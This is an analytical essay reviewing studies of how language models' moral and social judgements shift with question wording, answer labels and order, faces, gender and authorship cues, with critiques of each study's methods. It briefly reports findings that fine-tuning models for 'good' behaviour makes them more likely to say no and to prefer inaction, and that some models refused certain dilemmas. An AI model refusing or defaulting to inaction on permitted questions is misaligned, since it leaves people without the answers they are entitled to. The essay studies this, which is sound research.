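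The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting. People also often prefer to let a harm happen rather than cause it. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so the preference did not come only from respect for rules.

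Language models' greater altruism may partly be a preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option roughly half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75 per cent of the time and people about 50 per cent, even though the models would be no more willing than people to act to help someone else.

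When a question asks whether to act, answering "no" means doing nothing, so omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". In the second study, Cheung and colleagues therefore gave models and 474 people logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models' omission bias remained, but most models also leaned towards "no", so rewording the question reversed their decision or advice. The third study, with 491 people and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit, found both biases again. 404 Media reports an average gap between opposite wordings of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

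Some of these double "no" answers may be coherent. According to 404 Media, the Reddit questions ask whether someone is in the wrong for doing something, and whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. A person could sensibly answer "no" to both, because both choices may be permissible. But 404 Media also gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. The person on the call cannot follow both a "no" to leaving it and a "no" to staying on it.

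Of the two biases, the one involving the word "no" is more clearly a fault, because the word is plainly an irrelevant cue. The difference between action and inaction is at least relevant, since many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

### Where the biases may come from

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Maier told Dolan that the cause was training the model to behave in ways that the company and its users considered good.

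The version without further training is weak evidence by itself, because a model whose answers hardly depended on the question would also show neither bias. Centaur is more informative because it had further training too but showed neither bias, so the biases seem to depend on what the training contains. But the comparison covers one model family and does not isolate any part of chatbot training. Raters who rewarded refusals of harmful requests may have made the model more likely to answer "no" to other questions, or the example conversations may have had that effect.

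A bias towards one word can also distort comparisons between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini 1,000 times each whether to divert the trolley, and another 1,000 times each whether to push a man into its path. GPT-4o answered "yes" to diverting it 41.5 per cent of the time and never to pushing the man, while o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2 per cent and 40.1 per cent of the time. Answering "yes" to either question meant sacrificing one person to save others, so o1-mini may have been more willing to make the sacrifice or just more inclined to say "yes". The content of the question clearly mattered too, since both models said "yes" far less often to pushing the man.

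### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Labels can have larger effects than wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reused the driving dilemmas that Takemoto had given to language models. They reproduced his results for the smallest Llama 2 chat model almost exactly. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

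A model that always chooses "(B)" should show no preferences in a balanced experiment. Oh and Demberg traced such a model's apparent preferences to the program that generated the cases. In 75 per cent of the pairs that compared a larger group with a smaller one, the two groups appeared in the same order. A model that always picked one position would therefore spare the same group 75 per cent of the time, an average effect of 0.5 whatever the cases described. The order was the same in all 24,831 pairs that set passengers against pedestrians, so a fixed choice of position would look like an absolute preference for one group. If Ahmad and Takemoto's later test kept this order, Gemini 1.5 Flash's swing from favouring passengers to favouring pedestrians could have been a change in the position it picked.

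Oh and Demberg generated balanced cases and tested eight models. OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" more than 95 per cent of the time in both versions they tried. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 relied less on the labels and had clearer preferences, but many of these preferences differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. The earlier results are therefore unreliable estimates of the models' preferences, although Oh and Demberg do not show that all of them were wrong.

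They then put each case to four open models in 16 forms, combining the two sets of labels with eight templates. The templates swapped the labels, swapped the cases or made changes as trivial as a different separator. Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in all 16 forms for 12.61 per cent of the cases. Llama 3 8B did so for 1.28 per cent, and the two smallest models for almost none. Coin tosses would give 16 matching choices in only about one in 33,000 cases, so Llama 3.1 70B was clearly not guessing, but it was still far from reliable.

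Identifying why a model changes its choice requires varying the form of the question in more than one way. With the "Case" labels, Mistral 7B changed its choice 10 per cent of the time when the labels swapped places and 78 per cent of the time when the cases did. This is much closer to the behaviour of a model that always chose the first case on the page, which would pick a different outcome only when the cases swapped places. Oh and Demberg attribute the result to a preference for a particular label, but a model that always chose "Case 1" would pick a different outcome after either swap.

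For each attribute, Oh and Demberg also selected about 1,000 pairs that differed only in that attribute. They compared each model's answers to three prompts at a time and counted any disagreement among them as a reversal. Random answers would produce a reversal 75 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's average reversal rate was 16 per cent for choices between humans and pets, 22 per cent between larger and smaller groups, 59 per cent between fit and unfit people, and 70 per cent between women and men.

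Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. They also report that the models answered accurately when people died in one case and everyone survived in the other, so a failure to follow instructions is not the whole explanation. The figures for separate attributes support a narrower conclusion, that the largest model had a fairly stable preference for saving humans and larger groups. Where it had little preference, its answers depended mostly on the form of the question.

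### A search for a tendency to agree

People in surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to have it too, since they learn from text that people wrote. He asked five models questions about legal texts, using questions that have correct answers. He first had the models choose between two options, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". He then asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed.

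In English, every model rejected the first option more often when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it chose between the options. "No" answers were 31 to 203 per cent more frequent than choices of the second option. All but one model also answered "no" more often to the "disagree" question, and Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

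Braun's counts do not fully support that conclusion. When a model is asked whether it disagrees, "no" accepts the first option, but Braun compared the "no" answers with the model's earlier choices of the second option. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, 17 per cent more than the 1,265 times it had chosen the second option. But it had chosen the first option 2,129 times, so to be consistent it would have had to say "no" much more often than it did.

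A more direct test is whether the shares of "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions add up to 100 per cent, as they should for a consistent model.

| Model (English) | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

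On this comparison, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o was almost balanced. The yes-or-no forms made the models reject the first option more often, but not necessarily because they preferred the word "no". The original choice always listed that option first, so a habit of picking the first answer would have inflated its share. Braun's prompts also always put "yes" before "no", so the lean towards "yes" could be a preference for the answer listed first.

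### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these possibilities. A "yes" combines a verdict, which affirms what the question proposes, with a particular word and a particular place on the page. Reversing the question once cannot show which of them changed the answer. Huang therefore varied them independently:

1. Ask whether the model approves of a course of action, and in a separate call whether it opposes it. "Yes" supports the action in one question and "no" supports it in the other.
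2. Ask both questions with "yes" printed before "no", and again with "no" first.
3. For each order, subtract the probability of supporting the action in the "oppose" question from the probability in the "approve" question. A consistent model gets zero.
4. Average the two differences to get the effect of the word. Half the gap between them is the effect of position.

These invented probabilities are for supporting the release of the drug:

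| Question | "Yes" first | "No" first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of releasing it? | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Do you oppose releasing it? | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Difference | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The average difference is −0.20, a bias towards "no". Half the gap between the differences is −0.10, a bias towards the last answer. When "yes" comes first, "no" is last, so the two biases add up to −0.30. When "no" comes first, they partly cancel, leaving −0.10.

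With these questions, a preference for the word "yes" still cannot be distinguished from a tendency to affirm. To separate them, Huang used arbitrary labels for the answers, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Varying the question, labels and order in every combination gives eight versions. Averaging over these cancels the effects of the letters and their positions, leaving any tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment. This is the closest of these measures to acquiescence in people, though it does not show that a model is trying to please anyone.

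Huang applied the method to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, mostly in July and August 2026, with 1.35 million calls in all. The questions covered 20 established dilemmas, most of them from the materials that Cheung and colleagues used. The main analysis covers 18, because some models refused to answer the two about vets. Huang counts a decision as positive if it favours the better overall outcome over a moral rule.

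The largest gap between opposite questions was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. With "yes" printed first, the model chose the better outcome 91 percentage points more often when that meant answering "no" than when it meant answering "yes". The word accounted for −0.70 of the gap and its position for −0.21, while verdict attachment was close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Both models' results rest on incomplete data because some answers did not follow the required format. For Sonnet 4.5, fewer than half the sets of matching questions were complete.

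GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, its ordinary gap was only −0.08, so it would have passed a test that only reversed the question and balanced the order, but its verdict attachment was 0.42, the highest of any configuration. An ordinary yes-or-no question measures the combined effect of the word and the verdict, which can offset each other when they work in opposite directions. The verdict attachment persisted when Huang replaced the letters with numerals and other labels.

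Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13 when Huang reversed whole questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, so that the second asked about the opposite course of action. The data were then compatible with no attachment. The higher figure therefore applies to the pair "approve" and "oppose", which the model may not treat as exact opposites. Under a stricter statistical test, 20 of the 23 configurations still show some bias, which weakens Huang's broader claim that all of them do.

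### Measuring the stance without "yes" or "no"

Huang also asked each model to rate the two courses of action separately, to find out which it favours apart from any such bias. The 24 versions of the rating question varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the direction of the scale, and whether the question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what someone should do. The stance θ is the average rating of the course with the better outcome minus that of the course that follows the rule, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model rates releasing the drug at 0.7 and withholding it at 0.4, its stance is 0.3. The stance can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two average ratings are equal.

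For a given dilemma, the stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 from one form to another, depending on the configuration. Differences between dilemmas were much larger, spanning at least 1.35 in every configuration. The form therefore affects the ratings, but the ratings still reliably distinguish dilemmas that a model views very differently.

Huang then describes how the stance and the form of the question together produce an answer:

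p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ − m)/s))

Here p₊ is the probability of favouring the better outcome when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ is the probability when "no" does. The shift m is how far the form moves the decision, in units of stance. The width s is how gradually the probability rises as the stance increases, so a model with a small s is decisive even when its stance is weak.

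Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. At a stance of 0.1, p₊ is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88, and p₋ is 1 / (1 + e^1), or 0.27.

| Stance | "Yes" favours release | "No" favours release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 |

At a stance of 0.1, the model says "yes" 88 per cent of the time when asked whether it approves of releasing the drug, and 73 per cent of the time when asked whether it opposes this, so it favours release in only 27 per cent of its answers to the second question. At a stance of 0.9, it favours release almost every time with either wording. The shift is the same at both stances, but it is visible only near a tie. A larger width, s, also makes it harder to see. With s at 1 and a stance of 0.1, the model favours release 60 per cent of the time with the first wording and 45 per cent with the second, a gap of only 15 percentage points.

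A small average gap can therefore be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its tie, so its small gap was weak evidence of how it would answer harder questions, and its fitted shifts were large. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of the 18 near its tie, and its fitted shift for the word was still only −0.03. This is much better evidence of robustness, although a shift of about 0.1 in either direction is within the margin of error.

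### What reasoning changed

Models did not always reason more when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of calls and Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1 per cent. When models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's gap moved 0.70 closer to zero, Haiku 4.5's moved 0.31 closer and Opus 5's moved 0.28 closer.

With more reasoning, some pulls shrank while others persisted or grew. At its highest reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for the last answer, which went from −0.13 to −0.02, but it still preferred a particular word. Luna's ordinary gap hardly changed, while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. GPT-5.4 mini's gap grew from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at the low setting, then fell to 0.11 at the high setting.

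### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the fixed answers. The model read the dilemma and the two courses of action, then said in its own words what it would do. A second model classified each reply as favouring one course, favouring the other or making no clear commitment. A third model, from a different company, classified the same replies.

The two transcribing models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both classified. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a course at all, not about which course it chose. Both models found a clear commitment in 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies, which came from 21 of the configurations. The rate is high partly because of the instructions, since one of the prompts began "You must decide."

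This agreement shows that the replies were easy to classify, but not that a model would make the same decision again or that the wording of the open question had no influence. Comparing methods gives stronger evidence. Across the dilemmas in each configuration, decisions from free text typically correlated at 0.87 with both the graded stance and the average of the paired yes-or-no questions.

### Unstable judgement or a faulty format?

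These results could mean that models have no stable moral judgement. If changing a label can reverse a decision, perhaps the model was only choosing a label. Alternatively, a model may have a stable stance that a yes-or-no question measures badly.

The first explanation is hard to reject for the smallest models in Oh and Demberg's study, because Llama 2 chose almost entirely by label when it gave a valid answer. Huang's results make the second more plausible for newer models, because a model that chose only by label would not favour the same courses of action in ratings, paired questions and free text.

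Even when the correlation across dilemmas is high, the verdict on some dilemmas can be unstable. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 had a stance of −0.84 on a dilemma about Robin Hood, and the stance varied by about 0.12 between forms, so no change of form was likely to reverse it. On a dilemma about tax, its stance was −0.04 and varied by 0.13, so different rating questions could easily put it on different sides. The model has no settled preference on the tax dilemma, and using a better format or forcing an answer would not give it one.

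The explanation also matters less to someone asking for advice. If a pharmacist asks Sonnet 4.5 one yes-or-no question about a close case, the wording may decide the answer even if the model's ratings are stable. The pharmacist could avoid part of the problem by asking what to do and why, without offering fixed answers. Nobody yet knows how much such biases influence people. Maier told Dolan that the studies examined the advice, not users' reactions to it.

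### How question form affects people

Huang made no new comparison with people and used their choices from earlier research only as context. The form of a question clearly affects people too. Braun cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that acquiescence changes answers by around 10 per cent. People may acquiesce because they do not like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Negative phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" also affect their answers. But Oh and Demberg cite earlier work in which typing errors that people are known to ignore changed models' answers.

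People and models may react differently to the way the same question is presented. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* put dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with exactly the wording, options and rating scale that people had seen. Differences between the questions therefore cannot explain differences between the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that a model may prefer certain answer positions or labels.

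The human gap of 4.6 points in Cheung and colleagues' third study is much smaller than Sonnet 4.5's 91, but fairly close to Luna's 8. These figures come from different cases and differently worded questions. Huang's formula suggests they are also hard to compare because a model that chooses each option half the time probably has almost no preference between them, while an evenly divided crowd may contain hardly anyone that undecided. In that case, rewording the question would change few people's answers, even if undecided people were easy to sway. To compare susceptibility fairly, researchers would need to ask the same people for ratings and for answers to both versions of each question, some time apart.

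## Cues about persons and makers

A hiring committee may see an applicant's photograph, name or description by a referee, and a gallery visitor may read the painter's name on a label. Many people defend using some of these cues, at least for some questions, whereas few would defend basing a decision on the order in which the answers are listed. An applicant's face, for example, may be good evidence of how strangers will react to her but poor evidence of how well she will do the job.

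### Competence in a face

People judge character from faces very quickly, and these judgments influence votes and prison sentences, although research has found that they have little or no basis in people's actual character. Faces are therefore much more useful for predicting how voters will react to a candidate than for deciding whom to hire.

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested whether models judge character from faces too. They used computer-generated faces from earlier research, in which people had rated many faces. The earlier researchers had identified the features that went with looking competent or trustworthy, then strengthened or weakened those features in ten basic faces. Lehr and colleagues showed 30 pairs of faces to GPT-4o. Each pair contained two versions of one face, 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart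 on the relevant features. For each pair, they asked the model to choose the more competent face ten times and the more incompetent face ten times, balancing the order of the faces.

In a second experiment, the model had to choose which of the two people to hire as president of a large Midwestern university, whose technology startup to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the face that people tend to see as more competent.

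| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, closest pairs | Hiring and investment, all pairs | Hiring and investment, closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 70.0 | 75.2 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0 | 78.5 | 89.4 | 69.5 |

The three newer models relied on faces more than GPT-4o did when recommending whom to hire or fund. The smallest differences between faces did not affect GPT-4o's recommendations, but GPT-5 followed them nine times in ten.

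The models had no information about the two people except their faces, and the instructions were to rely on instinct when uncertain. The results therefore show that a face can decide the choice when nothing else distinguishes two candidates, but not that it would outweigh a better record of running universities. Still, applicants are often closely matched, and a committee that attached photographs to their files might get a recommendation based on faces.

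GPT-4o also chose the more trustworthy-looking face 72.7 per cent of the time. It picked the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7 per cent of the time when asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or the operator of a Ponzi scheme. Lehr and colleagues had dropped other questions of this kind because GPT-4o would not answer them, so the second figure does not reflect how often it refuses. The model probably had not just memorised ratings of these faces, because when it compared photographs of macaques, it judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be more trustworthy 66 per cent of the time.

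Comparable human data were available only for the competence faces, which people had rated on a nine-point scale. From these ratings, Lehr and colleagues estimated that people would choose the expected face 62.7 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4o chose it 87.8 per cent of the time. They also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on the same scale, 50 times each. The strength of the competence features explained 81.0 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings and 3.6 per cent of the variance in people's.

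The estimate of 62.7 per cent may be too low. It comes from the Thurstone model, which predicts choices closer to an even split when ratings vary more. Some of that variation may arise only because some people rate every face higher than others do, which would not affect a choice between two faces seen side by side. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average ratings of two faces differ by 0.9 points and the ratings of each face have a standard deviation of 2. The model then predicts that people choose the higher-rated face 62 per cent of the time. If half the variance comes from differences in how people use the scale, the correct prediction is 67 per cent.

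People often rated the faces with the strongest competence features as less competent than more moderate faces, whereas GPT-4o rated the extreme faces highest. This is one reason why the estimated human rate hardly rises with distance, from 60 per cent for the closest pairs to 64 per cent for the most distant.

### Who would make a good friend?

Warmth and a willingness to return favours are clearly reasons to want someone as a friend, and contempt is a reason not to. Whether gender is a reason is more debatable. Someone may want a friend of their own gender because of shared experiences, but changing the name and pronouns in a description does not change how kindly the person behaves.

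For *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 12 fictional students, of whom four were meant to be attractive as friends, four mixed and four unattractive. They asked 34 models to rate each student three times, in separate calls at a temperature of 0.7, using five statements answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

The models rated the students very consistently from run to run, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.965, where 1 means identical ratings. Different models also ranked the students very similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models. But some models were much more generous than others. Their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, so a rating of 5 could be above average for one model and below average for another.

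To compare the models with people, Mahmud and colleagues shortened six of the descriptions and turned the students into employees of a startup. Each description had two versions that differed only in name and pronouns, so that Dominic became Dominique. Fourteen models rated both versions, and 198 people each rated one version of all six. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.98 in both versions. But the models rated the attractive employees 0.49 to 0.66 points higher than people did, and the unattractive ones 0.49 to 0.57 points lower.

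The correlation describes averages and rests on only six employees, who were designed to be very different. Individual people agreed with each other only moderately (an intraclass correlation of about 0.55). None of the people rated the employees twice, so there is no way to tell how much of their disagreement was stable personal taste. The 0.55 is also not comparable to the models' 0.965, which measures how well each model agreed with itself.

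Changing the employees' gender had no significant effect on people or models. The models' average was 4.22 with the original genders and 4.21 with the genders swapped. With about 100 people per version, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller human bias. Opposite biases could also have cancelled out, for example if men preferred the men and women preferred the women.

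### A statement about gender and jobs

Gender can be evidence of someone's job. If a man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, the man is more likely to be the pilot, because most pilots are men. A person can accept the statistics and still think it unfair to act on them, because female pilots then have to keep proving something that people assume about their male colleagues.

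In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge someone who uses such evidence, and compared the answers with human data from 2019. In the main scenario, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and Person X says the man is more likely to be a doctor. In three other scenarios, both have carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, and Person X says the man is more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, respectively. Models and people rated the statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The table gives the average of the four ratings.

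| Job | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Butcher | 3.48 | 2.85 | 1.06 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.54 |

People judged the statements about the three manual jobs almost alike. Their averages span 0.34 points, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o and 1.33 for Claude. But people judged the statement about doctors much more harshly.

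The job is arguably a relevant cue. Person X's statement is better supported when more of the people in a job are men, and when the act is weaker proof of the job. Pouring concrete, for example, is weaker proof because many people do it without being construction workers. But someone who objects to any inference from gender should object whatever the job is. Neither view obviously explains the models' answers. Before hearing from Person X, Claude agreed that the man was more likely to be a firefighter in 61 per cent of its answers, but agreed about the construction worker in only 1 per cent. GPT-4o agreed in 0 per cent of its answers about the firefighter and 44 per cent about the construction worker. Between 36 and 42 per cent of people agreed in each case.

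Vitali and Banaji mainly argue that the models are hypocrites, as people are. In another experiment, each model first used gender statistics to estimate how likely a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was to be a pilot. Later in the same conversation, it condemned Person X for the statement about doctors. The median ratings were 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, compared with 3 to 4 for people.

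The models can be defended against the charge of hypocrisy by using their own figures. When Vitali and Banaji asked how many nurses perform surgery, both models answered "0%" at least 99 per cent of the time. Suppose that, before anyone mentions surgery, the man has a 70 per cent chance of being the doctor and the woman has a 30 per cent chance, and that half of doctors and 2 per cent of nurses perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, a man who has performed surgery then has a 98 per cent chance of being a doctor and a woman who has done so has a 91 per cent chance, so Person X is right. But if no nurse performs surgery, both probabilities are 100 per cent and Person X is wrong. A model that believes this is consistent when it calls the statement inaccurate, although it would need a further reason to call it unjust. The charge of hypocrisy fits people better, because many of them thought that some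 nurses perform surgery.

Condemnation also did not always affect what a model did. In a simulated payment task, Claude gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave Person X 14 cents and the other person 15 cents.

### Age, looks and skin colour in a rescue

In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) had nine models choose whom to rescue from the sea, drive home in the snow, throw out of a falling balloon or hit with a car. The scenarios described the candidates only by one or two attributes, such as age, disability, race or dress. Age and disability could matter in a rescue, because a child or a disabled person may be less able to swim, but skin colour seems irrelevant.

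In 50,400 trials by Xu and colleagues, the models tended to favour people described as modestly dressed, black, good-looking or disabled, and to avoid those described as luxuriously dressed, yellow, unpleasant-looking or non-disabled. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would choose differently.

The order of the options may explain part of the pattern. In the paper's list of attributes, "modest", "black" and "good-looking" each come first in their group, while "luxury", "yellow" and "unpleasant-looking" come last. Xu and colleagues kept the prompts constant and do not describe shuffling the candidates. In the car dilemma, the models mostly chose to hit the person in modest dress and the eight-year-old, who are also first in their groups. A tendency to name the first candidate would lead a model to choose the modestly dressed person both when asked whom to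 rescue and when asked whom to hit. It would not explain the preference for disabled people, who come second in their group.

### Liking a picture and believing a person made it

One argument for considering who made a work of art is that the work is something somebody did. People value the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker who felt and intended something, and an AI-made picture may lack both. The argument against is that the picture looks the same whoever made it. Hume's unprejudiced critic might refuse to look at the label. Whether the maker should count may depend on what is being judged, since the maker seems more relevant to whether a painting is a great achievement than to whether its colours go well together.

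Viewers often have to guess who made a picture because it has no label. In 2024, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged which of 50 pictures a person had made, and then named their favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 9,152 people who did both. These respondents attributed their own favourite to a person 76.6 per cent of the time, while other respondents attributed the same pictures to a person 54.6 per cent of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked in general and how readily each respondent answered "human". It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so recognition of famous paintings does not explain it.

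AI had made 55.6 per cent of people's favourite pictures and 52.2 per cent of the others they judged, so liking a picture was no guide to who or what had made it. Even among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37 per cent chose an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person must have made it because it moves them. Respondents named their favourite last, so they could have chosen among the pictures they had already judged human. Chen and colleagues therefore also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote it. This is evidence that the stated guess did not shape the rating, but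 it is not decisive, because the readers knew that the study was about authorship and may already have guessed who wrote each poem while reading.

Opinions of AI art give some evidence that beliefs about who made a picture affect enjoyment, and that enjoyment also affects those beliefs. If belief affects enjoyment, the link between them should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points for the most negative group and 16.6 for the most positive, as expected. But people who admire AI art have little reason to enjoy a picture less because they think it is AI-made, so the 16.6 points suggest that some people also treat beauty as a sign of a human maker.

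Experiments that assign labels can isolate the effect of what people believe about who made a work. Chen and colleagues cite several in which people liked the same paintings less after reading that AI had made them. In the poetry experiment, other readers were told that the poems were by named poets or by an AI program. The label changed their ratings by about as much as ratings differed, among readers who saw no labels, between poems they attributed to people and poems they attributed to AI. Some of the label's effect may have come from the poets' fame rather than from their being human.

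Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how authorship labels affect human and AI judges. As their title, *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, indicates, both groups favored writing labeled as human. A model could show this preference without valuing human effort, because it could learn from critics and readers that people usually praise human writing more.

### Agreeing with a moral judgement

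Who wrote a moral argument seems to matter less than who made a painting, because a good argument for releasing a drug is equally good if a machine wrote it. Authorship still matters when readers cannot check the argument and have to rely on the author's judgement. People can also hold a human adviser to account in ways that they cannot hold a program.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people the verdicts and written justifications that 30 other people and two GPT-3.5 models had given for the paper's 60 scenarios. The participants guessed whether each answer came from a person or an AI, earning a small payment for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the AI was text-davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was the later text-davinci-003.

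Agreement depended on both the true source of an answer and the source participants believed it had. Participants agreed more with answers that were actually from people in scenarios without a moral conflict (an effect size of 0.58), and more with answers that were actually from the models in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge (0.49). Impersonal dilemmas showed no clear difference. Participants also agreed more with answers they believed were human in all three kinds of scenario, with effect sizes of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.31 respectively. In personal dilemmas, this effect of belief was large for the answers collected with text-davinci-002 (0.84) but small and not significant for those collected with text-davinci-003 (0.11).

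Garcia and colleagues describe the effect of belief as an anti-AI bias. But they did not assign the beliefs, so participants may instead have attributed answers they disliked to a machine. The results give some reason to suspect this. Participants tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs against benefits, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that participants expected an AI to reason that way. Showing different people the same answer, randomly labelled as human or AI, would distinguish the two explanations.

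The preference for the models' answers in personal dilemmas may also have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Text-davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing someone less often than people did in those dilemmas, so participants who were reluctant to make such sacrifices would have agreed with its verdicts more often. Both models are several years old, and newer models' answers may differ in length, typing errors and the use of "I", all of which influenced participants' guesses about the source.

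### Do models amplify the effects of cues?

Lehr and colleagues suggest that models amplify human biases, and cite a growing literature that reports the same. Vitali and Banaji draw a similar conclusion about the condemnation of Person X, and Cheung and colleagues about omission bias. Strictly, a model amplifies a cue's effect if the cue changes the model's evaluation more than a person's. But a study can report a larger effect in models than in people for at least three other reasons.

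The model's answers vary less than people's, which inflates any effect measured in standard deviations, as it did when Garcia and colleagues compared personal and impersonal dilemmas. In the scenario about doctors, GPT-4o looks more than five times as harsh on Person X as people do by that measure (6.69 against 1.22), although its average rating was only about a quarter further below the midpoint of the scale than theirs. The figures for explained variance in the face ratings have the same weakness. A competent-looking face could raise people's ratings and GPT-4o's by the same number of points and still explain 3.6 per cent of the variance in people's ratings and 81.0 per cent in GPT-4o's, if people's ratings were scattered about 11 times as widely apart from the face's effect.

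In forced choices, a difference in noise alone can produce a difference in percentages. Under the Thurstone model, GPT-4o's 87.8 per cent and people's 62.7 per cent imply that the gap between two faces, relative to the noise, is 3.6 times as large for GPT-4o as for people. The percentages fit two explanations equally well. Either the faces differ 3.6 times as much in GPT-4o's evaluation as in people's, or they differ equally and GPT-4o's noise is less than a third of people's.

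The third reason is that researchers compare one model with an average of many people, and that average can look moderate even if each person's choices are firm, as in the driving dilemmas. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how much of the difference comes from stronger bias and how much from more uniform answers.

They also suggest that people may hide their biases, in which case the models' answers would be closer to what people really think. This could explain why people's ratings of competence varied so little between faces. But it does not easily explain why people often rated the most extreme faces below more moderate ones, since someone who wanted to seem fair would have no reason to reverse the order.

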